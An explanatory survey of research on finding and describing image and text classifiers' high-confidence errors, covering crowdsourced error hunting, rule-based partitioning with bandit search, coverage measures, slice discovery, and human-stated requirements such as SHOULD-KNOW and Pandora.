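# Describing a classifier's confident errors in human terms

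## Confident errors and the regions where they gather

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Engineers train it on examples that people have labelled, then use it on unlabelled inputs. With each label, most classifiers also output a confidence score between 0 and 1, which should reflect how likely the label is to be right. Sometimes the label is wrong even though the score is close to 1. These confident errors tend to have something in common, and researchers have looked for ways to find the groups they form since at least 2011. More recently, researchers have also tried to describe the groups in terms that people understand, such as "kitchens the model labels as conference rooms because it misses the oven". With such a description, a user would know when to distrust the model and an engineer would know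 what to look for in the training data.

A neural network's confidence usually comes from the last step of its computation. The network produces one number per label, the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest is used as the confidence. With two labels, the confidence can therefore never fall below 0.5. Shin and Kim (2026) write in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that deployed image classifiers accept confident predictions automatically and abstain on the rest, so a confident error passes without warning into whatever uses the output.

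Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is a poor guide when one label is rare. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost consider a classifier that looks for hate speech on web pages, which fewer than one page in 1,000 contains. If 20 of 20,000 random pages are hateful and the classifier is right on 95% of each kind, it flags 19 hateful pages and misses one, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 19,980 benign pages. Recall is the share of hateful pages that the classifier flags, here 19 out of 20, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are hateful, here 19 out of roughly 1,020, or less than 2%. An inspector would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find the one miss. The same measures apply to a search for a model's errors, where recall is the share of the errors that the search finds and precision is the share of its findings that really are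 errors.

### Unknown unknowns

Attenberg and colleagues called confident errors "unknown unknowns", after a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defense secretary. Let M(x) be the label that a classifier gives to input x, y the correct label, c(x) the classifier's confidence and τ a threshold (this notation is close to that of Bansal and Weld (2018) in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*). Then x is an unknown unknown if M(x) ≠ y and c(x) ≥ τ. It is a known unknown if M(x) ≠ y and c(x) < τ, because the low confidence is a sign that the label may be wrong. Researchers choose the threshold. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) set it at 0.65 in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, and Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) set it at 0.90 in *FALCON-Discover*, so a wrong answer given with confidence 0.8 is an unknown unknown in the first paper but not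 in the second.

The standard example comes from Lakkaraju and colleagues. Suppose the training photographs show black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Nose shape and whiskers would separate dogs from cats, but in these photographs colour also does so perfectly. A model that has learned to use colour alone will label white dogs "cat" with high confidence. White dogs are a blind spot of this model, meaning a region of similar inputs in which unknown unknowns are concentrated.

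A white dog need not be an outlier, an input unlike most others. A classifier can label outliers correctly and have blind spots where inputs are plentiful. Shin and Kim report that methods built to flag anomalous inputs are consistently worse at predicting a classifier's errors than its plain confidence score. When the kind of photograph changed, they found it more useful to ask whether an input was unusual for the label it had received than whether it was unusual overall. A white dog, for example, is ordinary among all animal photographs but unusual for the label "cat".

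Inputs from a class that was absent from training are a separate case. Han, Dong and Demartini's *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* shows an aeroplane that a classifier labelled "bird" with confidence 0.999. The classifier had only three labels, zebra, bird and train, so it could not have labelled the aeroplane correctly, whereas the label "dog" was available for the white dog. Both errors are unknown unknowns by the definition above, but they have different causes. Research on recognising unfamiliar classes often uses "unknown unknown" to mean the unseen class itself, as *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis* (2021) does. An aeroplane labelled "bird" at 0.55 would be an unknown unknown in that sense but a known unknown in Attenberg's.

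Poor calibration is a different problem. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy on average, so that nine in ten of the predictions it makes at 0.9 are right. If a model labels 1,000 photographs "cat" at exactly 0.9 and 900 of them show cats, its calibration is perfect. The 100 errors may be scattered over all sorts of pictures, or they may be the only 100 white dogs in the set, in which case the model is wrong about every white dog. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) study grouping loss, which arises when inputs share a score but have different true probabilities. Adjusting the scores cannot remove it, because any rule that maps 0.9 to another number gives the dogs and the cats the same new score.

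### Why checking the least certain cases misses them

When people can check only a few predictions, the obvious plan is to check those the model is least sure of. This plan has a long history in active learning, where a model in training picks the examples people should label next. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) explains that a common method requests the examples closest to the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to the other. These examples are informative because their labels may move the boundary.

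For a finished classifier, the same plan means reviewing predictions in order from lowest confidence to highest. Reviewers reach the first unknown unknown only after checking every prediction below τ, and the budget normally runs out long before that. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) gives the example of a model that refers a photograph to a person only when it is unsure whether the photograph shows a cat. Counting errors hides the problem because, as Attenberg and colleagues point out, a reviewer who samples only low-confidence cases will find the most errors, but all of them will be known unknowns.

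Confidence is still somewhat useful for finding errors among predictions above the threshold. Lakkaraju and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which confident predictions to check. Their own method, which sorts inputs into groups and returns to the groups where errors have turned up, did better than checking the least certain predictions first. It also beat two methods that looked for outliers, although those had access to the training data and theirs did not. Bansal and Weld found that checking the least certain predictions first beat the grouping method when they used a measure that rewards finding varied errors, instead of Lakkaraju's, which rewards finding many. They had expected this because the grouping method keeps returning to where it first found errors.

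*Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (2026) examines PARSeq, a model that reads text in photographs. PARSeq was far less accurate on the rarest letter combinations than on those of medium frequency, yet it was more confident in its wrong readings. It tended to replace an unfamiliar string with a familiar word.

### Beat the Machine

In 2011, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost worked on the problem of a firm that wanted to keep advertisements off pages with hate speech or adult content. The firm most feared errors in which its classifiers confidently labeled offensive pages benign. Nobody reports such errors, so the firm would usually never learn of them. The researchers decided to pay people to look for them.

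In the first version, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk submitted web addresses that they thought the classifier would get wrong. They earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each one that trusted judges confirmed as an error. Judging took minutes to hours, and in the meantime workers did not know how well they were doing. The researchers therefore had the system show the classifier's output immediately and award provisional points. This exposed two other problems. Some workers looked for easy errors, benign pages flagged as hateful, which are plentiful when hate speech is rare. Others submitted random addresses and always claimed that the classifier was wrong.

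Splitting the task in two dealt with most of this. One task was only for offensive pages that the classifier passed as benign, and the other was only for benign pages that it flagged. The system could immediately reject any page whose classification did not fit the task. The last change was to make the bonus rise with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. An error at close to 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one at 75% earned proportionally less. A page that the classifier got right with only 60% confidence also earned a little.

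The researchers compared the game with stratified sampling, the usual way of auditing such a system. An auditor divides the confidence scale into equal bands and draws the same number of pages from each. This finds more errors than purely random sampling because the sample includes a higher proportion of pages the classifier is uncertain about.

| Classifier | Errors among pages from stratified sampling | Errors among pages from the game |
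|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

These percentages somewhat overstate the game's success, because workers saw the classifier's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page, and the pages they decided against were not counted. The severity of the errors is more informative. In a quarter of the errors from the game, the classifier had labeled the page benign with 100% confidence, whereas most errors from stratified sampling lay near the decision boundary.

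To test whether these errors followed a pattern, Attenberg and colleagues used only the errors that workers had found to train a new model, which had to tell offensive pages that the old classifier had missed from benign pages that it had flagged. The new model did fairly well on errors held back from its training, which it could not have done if each error were a one-off. It also did better than a model trained and tested in the same way on pages from the stratified sample, and each model did badly on the other's pages. The researchers concluded that the game had uncovered whole areas that the classifier had systematically ignored and that auditing by confidence had left unexplored.

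That is the main early reason to think that confident errors can be described at all, but it does not establish that they can. The new model separated one kind of error from another, but it did not separate errors from correct predictions, which a person would need to do to know where the classifier fails. Some of the coherence may also come from the workers, since anyone who had earned 50 cents with one page had good reason to look for another like it. Finally, a person may not be able to describe a pattern even if a model can learn it.

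People find candidate errors easily. In 2021, Aroyo and Paritosh ran a successor contest, CATS4ML, in which participants searched a public collection of photographs for images that several models would mislabel. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023) reports that ten people submitted more than 14,000 image-label pairs. Of these, 13,683 were valid, but the only requirement was that the label be one of the contest's 23, so the figure counts attempts rather than confirmed errors.

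### The clustering assumption

Lakkaraju and colleagues later turned the finding from *Beat the Machine* into two explicit assumptions that their method depends on. The first is that unknown unknowns caused by biased training data gather in certain regions rather than occurring at random. The second is that the features available to the searcher can distinguish those regions from the rest.

If the first part is false, and confident errors are spread evenly across all groups of inputs, then finding one gives no hint of where the next might be, and choosing groups at random works as well as any strategy. The second part can fail even when the first holds. Suppose the searcher's only feature is coat colour. The searcher then can't distinguish the white dogs in the blind spot from white cats, which the model labels correctly, so no algorithm would do better than random search. A description would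 fail for the same reason, since it could be no more specific than "white animals".

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the assumption that unknown unknowns cluster by measuring the entropy of their distribution across groups of inputs. Entropy is lower when the errors are concentrated in fewer groups, and it was 32–37% lower than after the inputs were shuffled among groups of the same sizes. In three of the four datasets, however, they had created the errors by removing a kind of example from the training data, which guaranteed some clustering. They removed nothing in the fourth, where a model trained on reviews of electronics had to judge reviews of books, and its errors also clustered.

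In a replication, Bansal and Weld removed black cats from the training photographs and looked at the first five confident errors that an ideal version of the grouping method would return. Most were mackerel tabbies near a cage, which was apparently not the weakness they had meant to create, though five pictures are a very small sample.

Cenacchi and colleagues tested whether confident errors concentrate, without planting any errors themselves. On seven tabular datasets, they ranked each classifier's predictions by several warning signs: the confidence score, the distance to training examples and their agreement, and the stability of the prediction under small changes. Reviewing the top 20% of the ranking caught 67–74% of the errors made with confidence of 0.90 or above on four datasets and 22–44% on the other three, compared with about 20% for a random sample of the same size.

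The high figures support clustering less strongly than they appear to. On three of the four strong datasets, the researchers also ranked predictions by each type of warning sign separately. Signs computed from the confidence score alone caught 80% of the confident errors on average, while signs based on nearby training examples caught 33%. So the errors gathered mainly at particular confidence levels, and a confidence level is not a describable kind of input.

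Evidence from a neighbouring field is more encouraging about content. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) covers errors of any confidence in programs and chemical formulas written by language models. For one model writing compiler code, three simple text filters caught 51.7% of the errors. One filter, which only looked for three nonexistent operators, caught 35%. All 20 filters together missed about a quarter of the errors.

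Han and colleagues' main objection to searching by region is that some unknown unknowns may be so sparse that no selected group contains them. A method that checks only the promising groups will always miss these errors. They propose examining every confident prediction instead, which finds scattered errors but takes much more human work. Errors that have nothing in common can only be listed individually.

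## What counts as a description of a failure region

Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find individual errors, and Lakkaraju and colleagues sorted inputs into groups so that finding one error would help find others. Describing a group is a separate task. A worker can submit a misclassified web page without knowing what it has in common with other errors. An algorithm can put fifty misclassified photographs in one cluster, but someone still has to work out what they have in common and whether the classifier also fails on other photographs of that kind.

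### A condition and a claim

A description consists of a condition and a claim. The condition is stated in concepts, and a person can check it on a new input. The claim is that the classifier makes mistakes more often where the condition holds than where it does not. For the classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs by colour, the condition might be "the photograph shows a white dog". The phrase "kitchens the model labels as conference rooms because it misses the oven" also names a cause, which a description does not need. If the model mislabels kitchens unusually often, the description "kitchens" is correct whether or not missing the oven is the reason.

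Many conditions are explicit rules, which Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) arrange in decision trees in *Towards Accountable AI*. Other researchers use triples of concepts with plus or minus signs, or free text.

*Measurement Under Selection* (2026), an analysis of how to audit language models, measures the claim by a quantity called lift:

lift = err(inside) − err(outside)

Here err(inside) is the share of wrong answers among the examples that meet the condition, and err(outside) is the share among the rest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test photographs show white dogs. If the classifier is wrong about 90 of those and 45 of the other 900, the error rates are 90% and 5%, and the lift is 85 percentage points.

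Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, compare a group with all images of the same class, including the group itself, and call the difference the performance gap. If the 1,000 photographs were one such class, the overall error rate would be 13.5% and the gap 76.5 points. If a share p of the images meets the condition, the gap equals (1 − p) × lift. The gap is therefore close to the lift for rare conditions, but only half the lift for a condition that covers half the images.

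Only errors above the confidence threshold count towards a blind spot. *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) searches for groups in which a model is exceptionally certain or uncertain. It measures certainty by how many labels a statistical procedure has to keep to include the right one with a chosen probability. A low number means the model is certain, but the model may well be right about that group, so certainty alone doesn't make it a blind spot.

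The result also depends on which inputs the researchers compare. For medical images, *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) compares only images with the same correct label. This prevents an attribute from looking harmful merely because it is common in a class that the model often gets wrong. However, only an auditor who knows the correct labels can check whether an image fits a description that depends on them. A person who can see that a photograph shows a dog does not need the classifier, so "white dog" is of little use as a warning. A user can apply "white animal that the model labels 'cat'" without knowing the correct label, but this description also includes white cats. If 100 white dogs and 300 white cats all receive the label "cat", the classifier is wrong about only a quarter of the photographs that fit the description.

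The claim also has to hold for inputs other than those that suggested it. Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (*SubROC*, 2025) searched tabular datasets for groups in which a classifier was bad at ranking positive cases above negative ones. When the search did not favour larger groups, the five worst groups in a census dataset averaged only 25 members. On data the search had not used, only one of the five was significantly worse than random groups of the same size and class balance.

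### Why example images and heat maps fall short

Slice discovery methods for images usually output sets of pictures, and Johnson and colleagues tested whether people could turn these into correct descriptions. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and ran two slice discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, on photographs of five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 sets of 20 images and, for each set, described a group of photographs on which they thought the model did badly. For comparison, a third of the sets were random samples of the model's errors. The researchers then looked for photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them.

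People can describe the same cluster of images in different ways. Three students saw each set, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the 40 sets that came from the two methods. For 30% of those sets, they wrote three different descriptions.

Suppose a description counts as correct when accuracy on the group it describes is at least 20 points below average. By that measure the clusters helped, since 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's sets were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random errors was statistically significant. How well a description matched the images made little difference. Among descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two methods' sets.

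Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods search for sets with many errors, so they can pick out the misclassified members of a group and omit the correctly classified ones. For example, if a model detects 180 of the 200 giraffes behind fences in a test set, its error rate on them is only 10%, but the 20 it missed look like a clear pattern when grouped on their own.

A saliency map, an image overlay marking the pixels that most affect a model's prediction, has a different shortcoming because it applies to only one image. If the overlay covers a dog's back, the relevant property could be the colour of the fur, its texture or the dog's posture. The map does not show which, so it cannot be used to tell whether another photograph has the property. It also does not show how often the classifier fails on photographs that do. Someone could propose a condition after looking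 at many such maps, but that condition would then be part of the description, with the maps as evidence for it.

### Specification sheets

Explicit rules remove some of this ambiguity. In *Understanding Where Your Classifier Does (Not) Work*, Duivesteijn and Thaele searched simulated data for conditions on the attributes under which a classifier did particularly well or badly. In a table of people, such a condition might be "female and lives in a rural area". Photographs do not come with attributes like these, so someone has to supply them.

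Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014), in *Towards Transparent Systems*, described the failures of two classifiers, one that recognised 60 celebrities by their faces and one that recognised 37 animal species. They wanted each classifier to come with a "specification sheet", a short list of the circumstances in which it was likely to fail. Their vocabulary for these descriptions had 73 attributes for faces, such as "bangs" and "pointy nose", and 85 for animals, such as "has paws" and "lives in forest".

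Their method first clusters the misclassified images by their attributes. It then trains a logistic regression for each cluster, which learns to separate the cluster's images from images that the classifier got right. The regression gives each attribute m a weight w_m, and it chooses the weights that maximise

Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w) − α Σ |w_m|

where x_i lists the attributes of image i, y_i is 1 if the image is one of the cluster's mistakes and 0 if the classifier got it right, and α controls the penalty on large weights. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. The remaining attributes form the rule, with a positive weight for an attribute that should be present and a negative one for an attribute that should be absent. The method then moves each misclassified image to the cluster whose regression gives it the highest score and trains the regressions again. It also gives more importance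 to attributes that most of a cluster's images share. The clusters settled after 3.6 rounds on average. One of the resulting conditions for animals was "is slow, and does not have paws".

Contrasting mistakes with correct predictions has the same purpose as comparing error rates inside and outside a condition. Many misclassified celebrities may have brown hair simply because many celebrities do, and a method that used only the mistakes would include brown hair in its description of the failures.

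To test the claim, Bansal and colleagues used the sheets to predict which new images the classifier would get wrong, assuming a user who recognises every attribute correctly. Averaged over all levels of recall, precision was 0.55 for faces and 0.71 for animals. Flagging images at random would give 0.45 and 0.61, because the classifiers were wrong that often. For faces, an automatic predictor that combined 21 sheets with the classifier's own uncertainty reached 0.68, compared with 0.64 for uncertainty alone. For animals, both scored 0.77. The sheets were moderately informative, but they covered errors of any confidence, so the result does not show how well such rules would describe unknown unknowns.

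In a separate test, Mechanical Turk workers with no training in what the attributes meant judged whether images fitted the lists of attributes. The majority vote of ten workers was right 85% of the time for faces and 74% for animals, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Descriptive Space Partitioning

Bansal and colleagues started from mistakes they already knew about. Lakkaraju and colleagues had to write their conditions before they knew where the mistakes were, because they assumed someone would have to pay to check each prediction. Their method, Descriptive Space Partitioning, takes the inputs that a classifier has confidently assigned to one "critical" label, for which false alarms are harmful, and divides them into groups, each with a rule.

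A standard algorithm for finding frequent combinations of features first lists the candidate rules. Each is a conjunction of one or more conditions made up of a feature, an operator (=, ≠, <, ≤, > or ≥) and a value. For a film review, a rule might be "excellent = 1 and plot = 0", meaning that the first word appears and the second does not. The method then gives each rule q a cost:

cost(q) = λ₁g₁ − λ₂g₂ + λ₃g₃ − λ₄g₄ + λ₅g₅

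| Term | What it measures | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ | How far the features of the rule's inputs lie from their average | Raises it |
| g₂ | How far those features lie from the averages of the other candidate rules | Lowers it |
| g₃ | How far the inputs' confidence scores lie from their average | Raises it |
| g₄ | How far those scores lie from the averages of the other candidate rules | Lowers it |
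| g₅ | How many conditions the rule contains | Raises it |

The λs set the weight of each term. By this measure, a good rule is short and covers inputs that resemble each other, received similar confidence scores and differ from the rest. The reasoning is that the classifier probably treats such inputs alike, so if it misclassifies one, it may misclassify the others too.

The task is then to choose rules that together cover every input at the lowest total cost. This is the weighted set cover problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time. The researchers therefore use a greedy method, which at each step picks the rule that covers the most uncovered inputs per unit of cost. For example, it would pick a rule that covers 60 new inputs at a cost of 20 over one that covers 100 at a cost of 50. The method stops when every input is covered,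 and an input that fits several chosen rules goes to the group with the nearest centre.

With N inputs, the greedy solution's total cost is at most about ln N times the minimum. For 5,000 inputs that factor is 8.5, so the guarantee is loose. It also requires positive costs, so the two subtracted terms must total less than the other three. The cost of the rules does not depend on where the errors are, so the partitioning supplies conditions without any claims about errors.

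Evidence for the claims comes from the search that follows. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat it as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here, each group is a machine. The algorithm first has a person check one input from each group. After that, it always chooses the group with the highest sum of the average reward so far and a bonus that is larger for groups with few checks. The reward is 1 for an unknown unknown and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for checking.

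Unlike a slot machine, a group runs out of inputs to check. The algorithm therefore weights each old result by the number of unchecked inputs left in the group now, divided by the number left when the result came in. If 90 inputs were left then and 45 are left now, the result counts half as much.

These rules produced the 32–37% reduction in entropy relative to shuffled groups on all four datasets: 10,000 sentences of opinion about films, 10,000 subjective and objective sentences, 50,000 Amazon reviews, and 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. Entropy is 3 bits when eight groups hold equal numbers of errors and 1 bit when two groups share all the errors equally. The rules also gave lower entropy than k-means, a standard clustering method, whether k-means used features, confidence scores or both.

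A person could apply the rules more easily to text than to photographs. The features for text were words, which anyone can look up. The rules for photographs listed superpixels, small patches of adjoining, similar pixels, and the researchers had to look at these patches to conclude that three of the groups were white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. The bandit concentrated on the dogs and seldom returned to the white cats, which the training data had included. The groups made sense, but their names came from people interpreting patches, so people could disagree about them just as they could about Johnson's sets of images.

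### Rules for people to contradict

*Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) uses rules that describe what the classifier predicts, instead of where it fails. A decision-tree algorithm produces short rules that approximate the classifier's confident predictions. One rule might be that the classifier confidently labels a film review positive if it contains "best" but not "bad". A worker then receives a review that fits the rule. If the review is negative, the worker has found an unknown unknown. If it is positive, the worker tries to rewrite it as a negative review that still fits the rule, such as "This was not the best film of the year". A worker who cannot do this rejects the task. A bandit algorithm uses the outcomes to choose the next rule.

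Vandenhof and Law tested the method on film reviews, food reviews and text messages, after removing part of the training data to create blind spots. They scored it by the number of unknown unknowns found, minus a penalty for the workers' effort. It scored 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% higher than Lakkaraju's method. Showing workers the rules helped a lot on two datasets but not on the film reviews, where the rules had a precision of only 60.7%. Choosing rules at random worked about as well as choosing them with the bandit. The comparison with Lakkaraju's method is somewhat uneven, because workers could write new texts while the older method could only pick existing ones, and a text written to defeat a rule may be unlike anything the classifier receives in use.

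A contradicted rule is close to a description of a failure region. Its condition is easy to check, but the rule is about what the classifier predicts, and a single counterexample does not give an error rate. Someone would still have to generalise from "not the best film" to a condition such as "negated praise" and measure how often the classifier fails on reviews that meet it.

### Many errors or many kinds of error

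Both of these methods earn the same reward for every unknown unknown. Bansal and Weld object that the tenth error from a known blind spot is worth less than the first error from a new one. They also argue that errors spread across a blind spot reveal more about its extent than errors bunched in one corner, and that an error among common inputs matters more than one among rare inputs. Their alternative measures how well the discovered errors cover the inputs that the classifier is likely to receive:

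U = Σ c(x) · max sim(x, q)

The sum is over all inputs x that received the critical label with high confidence, c(x) is the classifier's confidence, and the maximum is over the discovered errors q. The similarity sim(x, q) is close to 1 for nearly identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. If an input already has a similarity of 0.9 to one discovered error, another error with a similarity of 0.8 adds nothing for that input. An error from an unexplored region adds a lot, especially if the region holds many inputs.

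Bansal and Weld's algorithm checks the input with the highest expected gain in coverage, then updates its estimates of where errors are likely. On the same four kinds of data, it achieved 24–46% more coverage than Lakkaraju's bandit, and about 61% of the coverage that a greedy search would achieve if given all the errors in advance.

Coverage is a better goal for someone who wants a list of all the ways a classifier fails, but it assumes part of what a description has to establish, because an error "covers" its neighbours even if the classifier labels them correctly. Checks that turn up correct predictions add nothing to coverage, although Bansal and Weld acknowledge that they could help to mark the boundary of a blind spot. They are also needed to calculate any error rate. For the photographs, Bansal and Weld computed similarity from pixel values, so a white dog on a dark sofa may be closer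 to a white cat on the same sofa than to a white dog in snow.

### Hard cases

The rule "the 212th number in the network's internal representation is above 0.4" is not a description of a failure region, because nobody can check it by looking at a photograph or use it to decide which photographs to collect. This is true even if it picks out a classifier's errors perfectly and a computer could use it to trigger a warning.

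Most rules are less opaque than this but not perfectly clear, and mistakes in applying them quickly reduce their value. The condition with error rates of 90% inside and 5% outside, for example, holds for a tenth of the inputs. Suppose people correctly judge whether it holds 74% of the time, the rate for Bansal and colleagues' animal attributes, both when it holds and when it does not. Most of the inputs they pick out will be false matches, because the condition is rare. The classifier's error rate is about 25% on the inputs they pick out and 8% on the others, so the lift falls from 85 points to 17. A simpler vocabulary may work almost as well as the full one. When Bansal and colleagues dropped the attributes they thought lay people would find difficult, about a third of the total, average precision fell by less than 0.01.

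Some regions have no common name but can be described with a phrase, such as "mackerel tabbies near a cage" for the errors that Bansal and Weld found. People can also invent a label and teach it with examples, and the label serves as a condition if others then apply it to new images in the same way. Other regions need to be divided. *CB-SLICE* (2026) gives the example of a model that fails on men with blond hair, where young men and men with rosy cheeks may be separate failures within the larger group. In that case, two descriptions would be more useful than one. But if a region needs a separate condition for nearly every image, the result is a list of errors rather than a description.

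Two rules can also pick out the same images and suggest different causes. Siegl and colleagues note that this happens routinely in their searches, and Du and colleagues mention redescription mining, a field devoted to finding several descriptions of one group. If every tabby in a test set sits near a cage and no other cat does, "tabby" and "cat near a cage" pick out the same images and so have the same lift. The first rule suggests that the classifier has trouble with striped fur, and the second suggests that it has trouble with bars.

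Bansal and colleagues accept this ambiguity, arguing that a correlation that predicts failures is useful even if it isn't causal. That is reasonable for warning users, as long as tabbies and cages keep appearing together. Testing the classifier on photographs of a tabby on a sofa and a black cat behind bars would show which description holds more widely, because the two descriptions predict different results for each photograph.

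## What a model should know: collecting human requirements

A required concept is one that people say a model should use for a task. Calling an oven "missed" assumes that the model should have used it to identify kitchens. Counting errors can show that a classifier fails on kitchens, but people have to judge whether an oven should matter for the task.

### Four meanings of "should know"

The statement "the model should know about ovens" is ambiguous. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs of rooms show kitchens. An oven is visible in 80 of those 100 and in five of the others, which show places such as appliance showrooms.

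| Meaning | Claim about ovens | In the example | A kitchen with no visible oven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the class | Most kitchens show one | True of 80 of 100 kitchens | Is an unusual kitchen |
| Sufficient for the class | A room with an oven is a kitchen | True of 80 of 85 rooms with ovens | May still be recognisable from other concepts |
| Necessary for the class | A room without an oven is not a kitchen | False for 20 kitchens | Would have to get another label, wrongly |
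| Permissible as evidence | The model may count an oven in favour of "kitchen" | No count can settle it | May get the label on other permitted evidence, such as a fridge |

Ovens are therefore typical of kitchens and nearly sufficient, but not necessary. The first three meanings are about frequencies, and a biased dataset can satisfy all of them. In the training photographs of black dogs, white cats and brown cats, a black coat was typical of dogs and both sufficient and necessary for the label "dog". It still wasn't an acceptable reason for the label, because dogs come in other colours.

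The choice of meaning also affects what counts as a missing concept, a required concept that the model fails to use. Failing to use the oven can explain errors only on photographs where an oven is visible. If a model fails mainly on kitchens without a visible oven, it is more likely treating ovens as necessary.

### The SHOULD-KNOW task

*What Should You Know?* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) collects requirements for one photograph at a time. Its method, Scalpel-HS, describes the unknown unknowns of models that recognise rooms. Online workers supply the requirements in its SHOULD-KNOW task.

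Workers start from a scene graph, which a program extracts from the photograph. A scene graph lists the objects in a picture and the relations between them, each in the form [object, relation, object], such as [sink, next to, oven]. The relations matter because a sink next to an oven suggests a kitchen, while a sink next to a mirror suggests a bathroom. Judging a ready-made list is easier than thinking of concepts from nothing, and it keeps the vocabulary more consistent. The task then has four steps:

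1. Workers mark the extracted objects and relations as correct or wrong. This guards against the program's mistakes, which are common: the researchers cite an accuracy of 33% for objects and 59% for relations.
2. They rate how relevant each concept is to recognising the scene, from 1 (not at all) to 20 (highly), and give reasons. This separates what matters from what merely happens to be there. A bedroom may contain both a bed and a carpet, but the bed is much better evidence.
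3. They add concepts that the program overlooked, by typing a name and drawing a box around the place. For an attribute or a relation, they also specify what it applies to. Without this step, the program's blind spots would become gaps in the requirements.
4. They tick the smallest set of relations, and the smallest set of objects, that would be enough to identify the scene. This guards against long lists in which nearly everything gets a high rating.

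The last step is to collect a sufficient set. Each member is necessary only in the sense that the rest would not be enough without it. One photograph of a kitchen might need "oven" and "counter", while another, with no visible oven, might need "fridge" and "stove". These answers are compatible as requirements for individual photographs, but pooling them into a single list for kitchens can make "oven" look necessary for the whole class.

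A separate group of workers used saliency maps to describe what the model had learned. No worker was allowed to do both tasks, so the people who stated the requirements had not already seen what the model relied on. To check quality, the researchers read a random sample of the answers. That would catch careless work but would not show whether two careful workers would choose the same set for the same kitchen.

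### Pandora

In 2018, Nushi and colleagues asked people what information an ideal system should have and compared the answers with what a real system had detected. Their method, Pandora, uses both the answers and the detections to predict when the system will fail.

The system captioned photographs in three stages. A visual detector picked out words from a vocabulary of 1,000, a language model without access to the photograph turned them into 500 likely sentences, and a reranker chose the sentence that best matched the picture. The researchers ran it on 1,000 images. A caption counted as a failure if most workers found it unsatisfactory as a description for a visually impaired person. These failures include errors made with any level of confidence. Workers listed what a caption should mention, whereas the requirements in Scalpel-HS describe what evidence a model should use.

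Pandora describes failures in two ways. A content view relates failures to what is in the picture, and a component view relates them to how well each stage worked. The data for either view can come from people or from the system.

| | Data from people | Data from the system |
|---|---|---|
| Content view | Objects and activities that workers think the caption should mention | Objects and activities that the detector reports |
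| Component view | Quality of each stage's output, judged from workers' corrections | Confidence scores of each stage |

Pandora groups images with similar objects into clusters, such as kitchen scenes or baseball games, and fits a decision tree to each. A decision tree is a series of questions about an image that leads to a prediction, here whether people will accept the caption. One question in the tree for kitchens was whether someone was standing. If so, people usually rejected the caption, apparently because they preferred a more specific word, such as "cooking". In the baseball cluster built from the system's data, captions were mostly wrong when the detector reported a kite.

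The researchers tested the trees on images held back from training:

| Share of captions whose success or failure the trees predicted correctly | Data from people | Data from the system |
|---|---|---|
| Content view, one tree per cluster | 75.6% | 78.6% |
| Content view, one general tree | 59.7% | 62.8% |
| Component view, one tree per cluster | 74.7% | 78.0% |
| Component view, one general tree | 71.1% | 67.8% |

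People accepted 57.8% of the captions, so always predicting success would be right that often. The general tree built on human requirements was only two points better. For comparison, individual workers agreed with the majority verdict on a caption 84.1% of the time.

Separate trees for each cluster did much better, but part of the gain comes simply from knowing the cluster. For example, all the captions in the vegetables cluster were satisfactory, so its tree could score 100% by always predicting a satisfactory caption. Nushi and colleagues give figures for ten of the 30 clusters from each source. In the ten built from people's data, always guessing the more common outcome would be right 71% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the content trees. In the ten built from the system's data, the figures are 69% and 83%.

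The system's own signals predicted failure at least as well as human requirements did in three of the four comparisons. Human requirements clearly had no advantage, but the evidence that the system's data are better is weak, because the gap between the content views is only three points and the per-cluster trees used different clusters.

One reason is that the system's data contain its mistakes. The detector reported a cat in 20% of the images, although only 3.8% contained one. In 1,000 images, at most 38 of its 200 reports could be correct. A reported cat is therefore a good sign that the detector has made a mistake, which a list of what is really in the picture would not show.

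This weakens the case for collecting requirements if the only aim is an automatic alarm. But people are still needed, because the trees were trained on human verdicts about what counted as a failure, and nobody could have recognised the reported cats as mistakes without knowing what the pictures showed. "The detector reports a cat" is also a poor description for someone who sees only the photograph. Nushi and colleagues therefore treat the system's data as a way to help it anticipate its own failures, and people's data as a way to tell users when to expect them.

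### Should people set the standard?

The main argument for using human requirements is that the training data may be causing the model's errors, so it cannot serve as the standard. People know that dogs can be white even if the training photographs include no white dogs. People also invented categories such as "kitchen" and must decide whether to trust a model that applies them.

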